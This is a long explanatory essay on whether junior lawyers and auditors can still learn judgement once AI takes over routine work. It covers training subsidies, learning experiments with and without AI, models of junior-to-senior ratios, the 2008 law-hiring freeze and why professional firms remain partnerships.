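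**Subsidies.** Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training in judgement, according to Silicon Continent. Certification matters because money alone may not speed up training. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a trainee who arrives with a moderate amount of cash pays it to the senior and learns no faster, because the senior can now charge for valuable knowledge that she previously gave away. A grant paid to trainees could also end up with the firm in this way, but it does speed up training if firms compete for trainees. Where AI has made training unprofitable, even a grant that ends up with the firm could persuade it to hire a trainee.

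A government could also limit how long training lasts, which in the model makes seniors teach faster. Capping weekly hours alone may lengthen training. Kellogg Insight describes a related model of Rayo's in which hospitals respond to such a cap by training doctors for longer, and it recommends capping both. But when AI has already shortened training, a limit on its length could make training unprofitable.

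Competing firms could instead share the cost through an industry training consortium, another of Silicon Continent's suggestions. A firm that stayed out could still hire the people the others had trained, so a consortium would probably need compulsory contributions.

Rayo considers better schooling more reasonable than bonds or subsidies. In his view, universities should teach general principles that let graduates do more than AI from their first day at work. This would save firms the expense of bringing recruits up to AI's level. It would not give the senior more knowledge to sell, because the gap between AI's level and full knowledge would stay the same. Universities would also have to anticipate AI's progress, since a student who enters an American law school in 2026 graduates in 2029 and will have to outperform that year's AI.

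## Whether judgement can be learned without routine work

An associate who reviews two hundred contracts brings in money that pays for her training, and she may also learn to judge a contract as she reads. People who worry about AI and junior staff often treat the loss of that money and the loss of that learning as one problem. A loan, a bond or a subsidy can replace the money, but not whatever she learned by doing the work. If the reading itself builds judgement, a firm could have all the money it needs for training and still produce no new experts.

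### Learning by doing

The usual argument starts from tacit knowledge. A manual can list the clauses that matter in an acquisition, but it takes experience to see that an ordinary-looking clause is dangerous for a particular buyer. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* models novices who gain this knowledge by working beside an expert and end up as skilled as their mentor. Routine tasks matter in the model because they give the expert a reason to work with a novice. On this view, a junior could lose all her routine work and still learn as much if the expert had another reason to work with her.

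Psychologists offer a different reason to value routine work. Recalling a rule, checking a result and correcting a mistake make practice feel harder, but they often make learning last longer. If AI does these things for a junior, she may finish the task sooner but remember less of what it involved.

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that surgical trainees get less hands-on practice when surgeons use robots. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites, and used interviews to study training at 13 teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee operates too, but a robot lets the surgeon operate alone. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes a trainee who led much of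 a prostate operation by hand. Six months later, with a robot, she would have been lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. Her supervisor knew she needed practice, but she would have been slower and made more mistakes, and he put the patient first. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees in robotic surgery get "ten to twenty times less practice".

A few trainees learned anyway by specialising early, spending hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings, and finding ways to operate with little supervision. Beane, writing for the American Association for Physician Leadership, calls this "shadow learning" and says hospitals tolerate it because it gets results.

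Beane argues that automated document review cuts junior lawyers off from senior ones in the same way, though he gives no measurements for law. The comparison with surgery is loose, because surgical trainees lost practice at the operation itself, including the delicate part they most needed to master, while an associate who no longer reviews contracts loses a task that partners rarely do. A closer parallel would be a partner who uses AI to draft a merger agreement and no longer needs an associate to prepare the first version.

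### Sitting near experienced colleagues

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) measured how much juniors learn from having colleagues nearby. They followed software engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Engineers there must have colleagues review their code before it goes live, much as a partner marks up an associate's draft. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program. When the offices closed and everyone worked from home, that advantage shrank by 18.3 percentage points. The lost comments were disproportionately helpful ones, and new and young engineers lost the most.

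The firm later required staff to come in three days a week. Engineers whose whole team was in one building then became 1.4 percentage points less likely than others to introduce a serious bug, a large change when only 3.5% of programs had one. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together also kept writing better code after everyone went remote, which suggests they had learned something and were not just getting help.

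Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates because of this teaching. When a team that sat together hired even one remote member, feedback among the original members dropped sharply, probably because their meetings moved online.

These engineers wrote their own code and colleagues corrected it. The results therefore support the value of correction but don't show whether the work has to be routine. If AI writes the first draft, a senior's comments are partly about the AI's choices, and the junior may learn less from them. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking seniors how to write a piece of code and asked only about project conventions, business rules and system design. A senior's judgement is most valuable on those questions. But most of the developers thought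 that learning through AI was shallower.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers have tested learning directly by letting some people use AI while they practise or study, then testing everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these trials, including one by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics and one by Kumar and colleagues on talking empathetically. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports on people solving fraction problems. Barcaui tested undergraduates, as did Contractor and Reyes in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

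| Trial | People | Use of AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school pupils | Ordinary chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Chatbot that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Fraction problems | 585 people | Help during practice | Solved 71% of problems, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Help with two coding tasks | About 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz |
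| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | Study aid | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Help with study and an essay | 0.27 standard deviations higher, lasting a week |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people | Feedback on their own practice | 0.98 standard deviations better |

The kind of help AI gives seems to explain much of the difference in how well people learn. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, both using GPT-4, and only the version that gave out answers lowered exam scores. Kumar and colleagues had people do the talking themselves while AI judged and guided them, and these learners improved most.

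Shen and Tamkin's trial comes closest to learning on the job. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they did worst on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think those without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who let AI write or repair the code averaged below 40%. But these subgroups had two to seven members, who chose how they worked, and more diligent people may be more likely to ask for explanations. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for AI's help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it.

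There is similar evidence from a much larger and longer study. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. They estimate that pupils who took up AI got better marks for homework but worse marks in closed-book exams. A partner who saw only an associate's finished memos would be in the position of a teacher who saw only the homework.

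### What law students learned

The Minnesota trial of law students had a more encouraging result. Students wrote a first memo with or without AI. All of them then worked without AI to answer six closed-book questions and write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. The researchers had predicted that students who had used AI would do worse, but they did no worse on the questions and wrote better second memos.

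Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he believes AI helped the students understand the rule in the first place. Their advantage on the second memo disappears after accounting for the quality of the first one.

Better notes could also explain the result. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group was working from a stronger document that AI had helped to write. That would produce the same result even if the group understood the law no better, and it would fit the closed-book questions, on which the researchers report neither harm nor gain.

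A reader raised another objection in *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. The students had only 75 minutes to read the sources and write the first memo, so those using AI may have done better only because the others had to read in a hurry. One of the researchers replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that the group without AI took 69 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many of them ran short of time.

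The researchers had told the AI group to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, which a busy associate may not do. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave some criminal-justice undergraduates an AI summary of a court decision instead of an extract from it. The summary left out too much for those students to answer questions about the case fully. Schwarcz himself is cautious about letting first-year law students use AI, and says there are no data on its long-term effect on lawyers' skills.

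### When professionals lose the tool

Experienced people may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at several medical centres, before and after the centres introduced it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that they found the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the figures do not prove that AI caused the decline.

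Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training used AI to do data-science tasks. The consultants could not do the tasks once the AI was removed, because working with it had not taught them to do the work alone. A firm that wants juniors to take on harder work earlier with AI's help should expect some of them to look more capable than they are.

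### Whether routine work taught much

Tom Martin, a law professor, thinks firms are losing less than they fear. In *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers*, he dismisses some of the old tasks as "busy work that pretends to be training". He points out that juniors' tasks have changed before, when legal research moved from books to databases. He offers no measurements, but his view of repetitive work is plausible, because an associate probably learns more from the first twenty contracts than from the last twenty.

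If some kinds of practice teach more per hour than routine review, a firm could replace many hours of review with far fewer hours of that practice. Suppose AI takes over 600 hours of an associate's document review a year, and an hour of drafting with a partner's comments teaches three times as much as an hour of review. Then 200 hours of drafting would make up for the loss. If the partner spends one hour commenting for every five the associate works, she would spend 40 hours a year on one associate, or 120 on three. These ratios are invented, but training does take up senior people's time, as the retailer's experienced engineers found.

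AI could do some of the commenting. The large gains in Kumar and colleagues' trial suggest that juniors could rehearse a difficult client conversation with AI before having a real one. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, tested simulation in law. The team analysed results for 111 students who prepared for bar-exam questions with the same AI model in one of three forms. Scores rose by 22.8 points out of 100 for students who worked through scenarios with several AI characters, by 15.7 for those who used an ordinary chatbot, and by an amount in between for those whose chatbot played a tutor. But written answers improved by similar amounts in all three groups. The team built the product it was testing, no group studied without AI, and a follow-up four weeks later was too small to show whether the advantage lasted.

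Novices also need feedback specific enough to act on. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students revised their work more often when AI feedback included specific changes than when it only prompted them to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best.

Employers and law schools have begun to experiment with how they train juniors. Jacob Murad's law firm moved juniors to client calls and presentations. Martin proposes rotating new lawyers through jobs such as monitoring the firm's use of AI or maintaining its library of standard clauses. That would teach them how AI fails, though perhaps not how to advise a client. *Generative AI in Legal Education* collects law schools' experiments with AI and adds a two-year experiment with different ways of teaching students about it. The retailer's office rule brought juniors closer to the people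 who corrected them, and its results were measured. If better training makes juniors learn faster, it also changes how many of them a firm needs, which is covered in *The ratio of juniors to seniors after automation*.

### How far the evidence applies to law and audit

Most of this evidence comes from programming, medicine and study tasks. The colonoscopy study is the most relevant to audit, because a doctor searches many normal images for a rare growth, much as an auditor searches many valid transactions for a false one. If using AI weakens a doctor's ability to spot growths, it could also weaken an auditor's ability to spot false transactions, and perhaps an associate's ability to check contracts. But that study has one of the weakest designs.

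Mistakes show up faster in programming than in law. Faulty code often fails within seconds, so a programmer can learn from it without help. A badly drafted clause may do no harm until a dispute years later, and an associate will not know she missed something unless somebody tells her. Routine legal work probably teaches less by itself than routine coding does, and a partner's corrections matter more.

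The legal experiments also test only part of judgement. Another reader on Leiter Reports distinguished applying a known rule to new facts, as the Minnesota students did, from working out how to approach a client's problem when nobody has supplied the framework. Partners are paid largely for the second skill, which none of these trials tests. The trials are also short. The longest delay before a test in the table is 45 days, in Barcaui's trial, while a lawyer takes about a decade to make partner. The trials also used older AI that people had to question. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that complete a task without questions from the user along the way, because composing a question makes people think.

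On balance, the evidence suggests that juniors have to attempt work themselves and have it corrected to learn judgement. The evidence that this must be the routine work AI now does is much weaker. A firm that automates document review can probably still train good lawyers if it gives them other work to attempt and partners make time to correct it. The greater danger is that juniors will hand the new work to AI as well.

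Firms could check whether juniors are learning judgement without routine work. Fan proposes linking records of how people use AI to tests of what they can do without it. A large law firm may already have such records for its associates, and could ask each class to review a contract without AI once a year.

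## The ratio of juniors to seniors after automation

A firm whose juniors learn faster needs fewer of them to replace the seniors who leave. Friebel and colleagues use this idea to model how AI changes the number of juniors per senior. They call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid and one with more seniors than juniors a diamond. They conclude that AI can permanently turn a pyramid into a diamond only by making juniors learn faster. If AI just makes people more productive, the firm shrinks but eventually returns to its old shape.

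### How many juniors it takes to replace a senior

The firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. Some people leave each year, and some juniors learn enough to become seniors. The number of seniors holds steady only if as many juniors qualify as seniors leave, so in the long run

span = *d* / (*q* × *s*)

where *d* is the share of seniors who leave each year, *q* is a junior's yearly chance of qualifying and *s* is the share of juniors who stay.

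Suppose 5% of seniors leave each year, 2% of juniors qualify and 80% of juniors stay. Every 100 juniors then supply 1.6 new seniors a year, while five of every 100 seniors leave, so the firm needs about 3.1 juniors per senior to replace them. If the qualifying rate doubles to 4%, it needs about 1.6. The firm becomes a diamond, with fewer juniors than seniors, only if the rate more than triples, to above 6.25%.

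The formula doesn't include productivity. Suppose this firm has 100 seniors and 312 juniors, and a senior does three times as much work as a junior. If AI lets everyone do 50% more, 67 seniors and 208 juniors can do the same work. The firm loses a third fewer seniors each year and has a third fewer juniors to replace them, so the same ratio still keeps the number of seniors steady. If AI instead doubles the qualifying rate, the firm ends up with about 134 seniors and 210 juniors.

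| What AI improves | Juniors | Seniors | Span | Junior pay | Senior pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors' productivity | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Falls | Rises |
| Juniors' productivity | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Rises | Falls |
| Juniors' learning | Fewer | More | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Junior employment falls in every case. A junior job includes a chance of earning a senior's pay later, so people will accept lower junior pay when senior pay rises or comes sooner.

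AI may not speed up learning at all. In the trials in the previous section, some people learned less with AI than without it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models this possibility by assuming that juniors become seniors only through unaided practice on work AI cannot yet do. They get less of this practice as they delegate more to AI and as AI becomes more capable. If the qualifying rate in the example halved to 1%, the firm would need many more juniors per senior, about 6.3. But it might not be willing to pay for them when AI does most of what juniors used to do. *The Capability Transfer* proposes giving juniors some of the remaining difficult work to do alone and accepting lower quality.

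### The lost cohort

A firm cannot change its number of seniors quickly, because they take years to train and few leave at a time. When AI makes everyone more productive, the existing seniors can do more of the work, so the firm cuts juniors.

Friebel and colleagues simulate how AI changes the ratio of juniors to seniors, using 100 tasks. Before AI, a junior completes one task per period and a senior completes 1.4. AI raises these figures to 1.02 and 2.42. In each period, 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave, and 79% of the juniors who stay become seniors.

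| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

In period 1 the 41 seniors can complete 99 of the 100 tasks, so there is work for only one junior. By period 2, 17 seniors have left and almost nobody has qualified to replace them. The remaining 24 can do only 59 tasks, so the firm hires 40 juniors to do the rest. Many of those juniors become seniors in period 3, and the firm cuts its junior staff again, with the number of juniors rising and falling by less each time.

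The people who would have started in period 1, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort", miss both the job and the training, while those who come next benefit from the shortage of seniors. In a version of the model where seniors and juniors need each other's work, the few people hired during the freeze gain later, because seniors are scarce and well paid by the time they qualify. The large group hired next finds jobs easily but faces a crowded senior tier once it qualifies.

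The swings depend heavily on how long a period lasts. If 5% of seniors leave each year, it takes about ten years for 41% to leave, so the simulated firm cannot correct its mistake for roughly a decade. Real firms hire every year, and with the yearly rates from the first example, the numbers would swing only if one senior did the work of more than 59 juniors.

At more realistic ratios, the firm adjusts smoothly but slowly. If AI makes everyone at the firm with 312 juniors 50% more productive overnight, the number of juniors it needs drops to 108, then recovers to 149 after five years, 173 after ten and 196 after twenty, on its way to 208. The span falls from 3.1 to 1.1 and is still only 2.2 after ten years. A graduate looking for work would therefore face a temporary drop in junior positions that lasts longer than the usual wait for partnership.

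This smooth path produces a lost cohort but no later shortage of seniors, because the firm always has at least as many as it needs in the long run. A shortage would occur only if firms cut more juniors than AI's productivity justifies, perhaps because they overestimated it.

### How well the model fits a partnership

The result that junior employment always falls assumes a fixed amount of work. Friebel and colleagues relax this assumption by letting lower costs reduce prices and attract new firms. If clients respond strongly enough to lower prices, total junior employment rises immediately, because experienced people take time to train. In that case, when junior numbers swing, a hiring boom comes first and a freeze follows. If AI makes juniors and seniors more productive in the same proportion and firms have no fixed costs, junior employment grows when the price elasticity of demand is above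 one. The same threshold applies to total hours in the discussion of cheaper legal work.

Growth also changes the span. Galanter and Palay's growth equation for law firms, rearranged, gives the same formula with one addition:

span = (*d* + growth) / (*q* × *s*)

With the rates in the example, a firm needs about 5.6 juniors per senior if it grows by 4% a year, 3.1 if it doesn't grow, and only 1.25 if its need for people shrinks by 3% a year. AI could therefore keep the ratio low until productivity stops growing faster than demand, and there is little sign that AI progress is slowing.

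The model also has no firing costs, but these matter less for juniors because many leave on their own. Associates have recently left law firms at close to the example's rate of 20% a year. A firm could go from 312 juniors to about 120 without dismissing anyone if it hired nobody for roughly four years, though students from four graduating classes would then find no jobs there.

Partners are harder to remove, and they also control who joins them. In the model, everyone who qualifies becomes a senior, whereas actual equity partners can protect their shares by keeping qualified people in the non-equity tier or letting them go. Faster learning could then produce a firm with more experienced lawyers than beginners but still many lawyers per equity partner.

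Friebel and colleagues leave out promotion incentives too, and these could make a freeze worse. A firm with too many seniors has a reason to delay promotions. Its remaining juniors would then have less reason to work hard or stay, so the firm would have even fewer people to promote later.

For a partnership, the amount of work probably matters most, followed by how far ahead the partners look. The managers in the model care about profits indefinitely, but a partner close to retirement may not. Suppose that for four years a junior costs the firm $50,000 a year more than he brings in, and after that he brings in $100,000 a year more than he costs. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even after six years. A partner who retires after five years loses money on him, unless she can sell her share at a price that reflects the firm's future (*Whether firms stay partnerships*). Asriyan and colleagues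 find a similar conflict between generations across the whole economy.

However, partners who freeze hiring are not necessarily short-sighted. They may have calculated correctly that the firm has enough seniors. In one extension of the model, seniors who trained at the firm are more productive than outsiders, which gives the firm good reason to train its own. Even so, it never hires more juniors than its current work requires, because what a junior adds to the future supply of seniors is worth less than the junior's wage today.

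### Afrouzi and colleagues' low-skill trap

Friebel and colleagues' firm normally recovers from a freeze. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, describe an economy that may not. People in their model learn by doing tasks, and their skill grows at the rate

*δ* × (*f* − *τ*)

where *f* is the range of tasks that exist, *τ* is the range that AI has taken over and *δ* is how much people learn from the rest. Cheaper AI increases *τ*. It can also increase *f*, because experienced managers use it to create new tasks, as when partners offer a service that used to cost too much.

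When people can learn a lot on the job, the economy has two possible long-run states at the same price of AI. In the first, skilled workers are plentiful and therefore cheap to employ, so firms leave many tasks to people, who keep learning. In the second, skill is scarce and expensive, so firms automate more, and skill stays scarce. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second. At the extreme, AI does every task and nobody learns on the job, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

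Employers have little reason to leave the worse of the two states. In a numerical example, firms earn almost the same profits in both, and nearly the whole loss falls on workers. Each firm ignores the value of what its workers learn, because workers can use those skills anywhere in the industry. In Becker's account, a trainee could solve this by accepting lower pay. In this model, one worker's pay cut is too small to change what a large firm automates, so many workers would have to act together.

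Afrouzi and colleagues derive a tax on the profits from automated tasks and a subsidy for the cost of creating and maintaining new ones, both at the rate

*T* = 1 − (1 − *κ*)^(*η* − 1)

*κ* measures the learning that employers ignore. AI should take over a task only if it costs less than 1 − *κ* times as much as a worker. *η* measures how slowly returns diminish as a firm produces more of the same thing. If *η* is 4, as in the numerical example, and *κ* is 10%, the rate would be about 27%. The appropriate rate is highest when the economy is closest to the trap.

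A general tax on AI would work less well, because it would also make new tasks more expensive to create. A wage subsidy would discourage automation and encourage new tasks, but it would lead firms to produce too much in every task that people do. Even the preferred tax would be hard to apply in a law firm, because when an associate and an AI system write a memo together, nobody can easily say how much of the profit came from automation.

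Afrouzi and colleagues revised the model in the summer of 2026, and the case for intervention became narrower because the market now goes wrong only at intermediate AI prices. While AI is fairly expensive, a fall in its price mainly creates new tasks, and people learn more. Once AI is very cheap, automation dominates and learning collapses, but even an ideal planner would then automate everything. The economy's long-run state now also depends on how much skill people already have.

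Nobody has estimated the model for law or accounting, so it cannot show whether either profession is near a trap. It does show that the recovery in Friebel and colleagues' model depends on a shortage of people to do the firm's tasks, which leads the firm to start hiring again. If AI keeps taking over those tasks and nobody creates new ones, the firm will have no work to hire juniors for.

### Diamond forecasts in 2009 and today

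In Friebel and colleagues' model, a 50% productivity gain lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors for years but not permanently. Many people now expect professional firms to change from pyramids into diamonds, with more staff in the middle than at the bottom. The paper quotes PwC's chief AI officer, who predicted this change because working with AI could raise productivity and speed by 50%. In the model, a lasting diamond would require faster learning, continued productivity growth or some other lasting change.

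Consultants tend to use "diamond" for a firm with three layers that is widest in the middle, while Friebel and colleagues' model has only two layers. Suppose a firm has 100 partners, 300 mid-level lawyers and 150 beginners. Its span, the ratio of juniors to seniors, is about 0.4 if the mid-level lawyers count as seniors and 4.5 if they count as juniors, so the same firm can be a diamond or a pyramid.

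Job postings give the forecasts some support. Friebel and colleagues compared American postings that asked for up to two years of experience with those that asked for at least six. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the ratio of junior to senior postings fell markedly in finance and technology. It changed little in accounting, where senior pay rose relative to junior pay, and the pattern in strategy consulting was mixed. They did not report figures for law. Postings show whom firms want to hire, so the ratio among the people they employ may differ.

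Lawyers heard the same forecast after the 2008 financial crisis. ABA Journal's *Law Firm Model Shifts from Pyramid to Diamond or Possibly a Pear* reports a consultant's prediction that firms would permanently hire fewer new associates and pay them less. Above the Law reports that his firm, Altman Weil, found that about 53% of law firms had reduced or stopped first-year hiring in 2009, and warned that the need for inexperienced associates "may never rebound". NALP (2009) reports that the managing partner of Hunton & Williams told a meeting of industry leaders in June 2009 that the boom of the previous five years had been the exception. But a recruiter from Skadden thought the existing way of hiring was too embedded to abandon.

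During the freeze, the number of new graduates hired by firms with more than 250 lawyers fell 46%, from 6,884 in the class of 2008 to 3,747 in the class of 2011, according to Leipold and Collins (2016) in *NALP Bulletin, December 2016*. Milne-Tyte (2010) reports in *A lost generation of new lawyers?* that many firms also paid new associates part of their salary to wait a year before starting.

Hiring recovered slowly. The same large firms hired 5,076 graduates from the class of 2015, about 1,800 fewer than in 2008. Burk (2019), in *The New Normal Ten Years In*, found that the class of 2017 got 26% fewer law jobs than graduates had a decade earlier. Large firms passed their 2008 peak only in 2022, according to LawHub's *Job outcomes and salaries*. NALP (2025) reports that private practice as a whole passed its 2007 record with the class of 2024, hiring 20,810 graduates. Predictions of a permanent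 decline were wrong, but they could have seemed reasonable to 2010 graduates for the next ten years.

A shortage of experienced associates followed. By March 2017, the legal recruiters Major, Lindsey & Africa reported that firms and companies were struggling to find mid-level associates, which they attributed partly to the small classes of 2009 to 2011. Firms began to consider candidates from lower-ranked schools and firms, and some hired lawyers back from companies. Recruiters profit when clients believe that talent is scarce, but the hiring figures support their explanation. More than a decade after the recession, Glatter (2022), in *Hiring Associates in a Depleted Pipeline*, still attributed Ontario's lack of mid-level and senior associates to the recession and the growth of companies' legal departments.

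This history resembles the smooth path more than the simulated swings, because firms did not respond to the shortage with a burst of graduate hiring above the old level. Lateral hiring recovered sooner than graduate hiring. It fell sharply in 2008 and 2009 (NALP, 2017), then rose by about 40% between 2009 and 2010 (NALP, 2011), while graduate classes were still shrinking. Firms also gave routine work to cheaper staff attorneys, because many clients had refused to pay for first- and second-year associates. Leverage rose over the longer run, so the pyramid survived by that measure. The forecasters were more accurate about the middle of the firm, which did fill up with non-equity partners.

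The recovery after 2008 is only weak evidence that hiring would recover from a freeze caused by AI. A recession reduces work temporarily, and when clients return, somebody has to review their contracts. If AI can review them, returning clients bring less work for beginners. The shortage of mid-level lawyers, which became visible six to eight years after the smallest classes graduated, is a better guide if firms still need them. If firms cut the class of 2028, the first they recruited with 2026's models available, they would start to notice the missing associates around 2034 to 2036.

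## Whether firms stay partnerships

Some of the partners who decide how many graduates to hire in 2028 will have retired by 2035, when a shortage of mid-level associates would begin to hurt the firm. Those partners have a financial reason to care about the shortage only if they own something whose value depends on the firm's future. Technology has previously changed who owns a profession's firms. In 1970 senior bankers owned most of Wall Street's leading investment banks. By 1999, when Goldman Sachs sold shares to the public, all the other largest banks had already done so.

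### Why professionals own their firms

Levin and Tadelis (2002), in *A Theory of Partnerships*, argue that lawyers own their firms, while hardly any software companies are partnerships, because clients find legal advice harder to judge than software. A buyer can test software before paying for it, but a client may not know for years whether legal advice was good. Equipment needs don't explain the difference, since both kinds of firm need little.

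Sharing profits makes partners choosy about whom they admit, which reassures clients. A company gains by hiring anyone who brings in more than their salary, but partners, as in Rebitzer and Taylor's model, want a newcomer only if that person brings in more than their share of the profits. Partnerships therefore admit fewer people, and their average ability is higher.

In the model, clients observe a firm's true quality with probability *μ* and otherwise pay for the quality they expect. A company keeps hiring until the ability *a* of its weakest recruit satisfies

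*μa* + (1 − *μ*)*p* = *w*

where *p* is the average ability in the firm and *w* is what anyone could earn elsewhere. For a partnership, each partner's share of the profits, *p* − *K*/*n*, takes the place of *w*. Here *K* is the firm's fixed cost and *n* the number of partners. In any partnership worth joining, that share is larger than *w*, so the standard for admission is higher.

When clients rarely see quality, a weak recruit hardly lowers the price, so both kinds of firm relax their standards. Clients expect this and pay less. The table applies the model to 1,000 lawyers whose work ranges evenly in value from zero to $1 million a year. Each could earn $500,000 elsewhere, and the firm's fixed costs are $50 million. Ideally, the firm would employ the 500 lawyers whose work is worth more than $500,000.

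| Clients' chance of seeing quality | Company hires | Company's surplus | Partnership admits | Partnership's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $75m | 316 | $58m |
| 50% | 667 | $61m | 447 | $74m |
| 25% | 800 | $30m | 632 | $66m |

A firm's surplus is what remains after fixed costs and $500,000 for each lawyer. A company has a larger surplus than a partnership when clients are likely to see quality clearly, because the partnership turns away people worth employing. The partnership does better if the chance that clients see quality is below about 65%. Below about 13%, neither can cover its costs.

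This model assumes that everyone in a firm is a partner, but large law firms employ several salaried lawyers for each equity partner. Levin and Tadelis suggest that a strict up-or-out rule extends the promise of quality to a firm's long-term staff, and that firms weaken that promise when they keep people they have passed over for partnership. By that reasoning, the growth of the non-equity tier has already made law firms more like companies.

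Equal sharing also gives the most able partners a reason to leave if they could earn more elsewhere. Levin and Tadelis think this may be why many law firms stopped paying partners by seniority and began paying them for the business they bring in. Better corporate legal departments probably contributed, because they offered top partners good jobs and were better at judging outside firms' work. AI could push firms further in the same direction if clients use it to check their lawyers' memos. But if it mostly makes weak work look polished, clients will find it harder to judge quality and will have more reason to prefer a partnership.

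### Why partners train their successors

A contract cannot easily specify how well a senior should teach a junior. Morrison and Wilhelm argue in *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital* that ownership solves this problem because a partner cannot sell her stake quickly or to just anyone. Clients eventually discover whether the partners are skilled, so an unskilled person would lose money by buying in. A partner who wants to sell her stake therefore has to help train a buyer.

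In the previous section's example, a partner who funds a junior alone and retires after five years loses $100,000 on him. If her successor pays her the $300,000 that the junior will earn the firm over the next three years, she gains $200,000. The argument is weaker at a firm that returns only the capital a retiring partner put in, because her payout doesn't depend on how well the firm has trained people.

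*Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* (Chen, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) explains that a partner's financial incentive to mentor is also weaker in a large partnership. Suppose an hour of mentoring costs a partner $1,000 in lost fees and adds $20,000 to the firm's value. With ten equal partners, her share of the gain is $2,000, so she mentors. With 229, the number of equity partners Simpson Thacher had in 2025, her share would be $87. She would lose money by mentoring, though she might still do it because her colleagues expect it.

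### How the investment banks stopped being partnerships

The New York Stock Exchange did not let member firms sell shares to the public until 1970. Investment banks then went public in waves. *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) attributes this to technology that made bankers' personal skill less important.

A traditional banker sold judgement and trust. She had to know which investors would buy a new share issue and persuade both the investors and the issuer to reveal what they knew, and she learned this from a senior colleague. Morrison and Wilhelm's *Two Modes of Investment Banking* describes how computers created a different kind of banker. The first spreadsheets automated valuations that bankers had learned to do on business-school blackboards. The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 gave bankers a way to price options, and by the 1980s their desktop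 computers were fast enough to use such mathematics in new contracts. Banks adopted the tools at different speeds. Morgan Stanley's mergers department, set up in 1974, used a minicomputer, while Lazard's still relied on hand-held calculators in 1979.

A banker could take these written methods to any employer with enough computers and capital, so mentoring, which partnerships did well, mattered less. Banks also had more need for scale, because clients who bought a complex contract needed to know that the bank could pay. Partnerships found it hard to grow, since each partner had to put up more money or the firm had to admit more partners, which weakened their reasons to mentor. On this account, a bank went public once the gains from scale outweighed the loss of mentoring and trust.

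Some of the timing fits. Partnerships' size and capital per partner began to rise in the 1960s, before the exchange changed its rule. Chen and colleagues also looked for the expected weakening of client relationships. They studied 16,280 share and bond issues between 1960 and 1998 by companies that had used one of 30 banks for their previous issue. Fewer than 40% of these companies switched banks before 1973, but about half did from 1985 onwards.

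To isolate the effect of a bank's size, Chen and colleagues used the cost of computing when each partner joined. Banks whose partners had joined when computing was cheap had more capital. Using only the differences in capital predicted by computing costs, they estimate that 1% more capital raised a client's chance of leaving by about 0.4 percentage points. A simple comparison shows almost no link between capital and switching, so the finding depends on the method. The banks predicted to have more capital also had newer partners, who may have had weaker ties to clients anyway. Client loyalty is also only indirect evidence of how well the banks trained their juniors.

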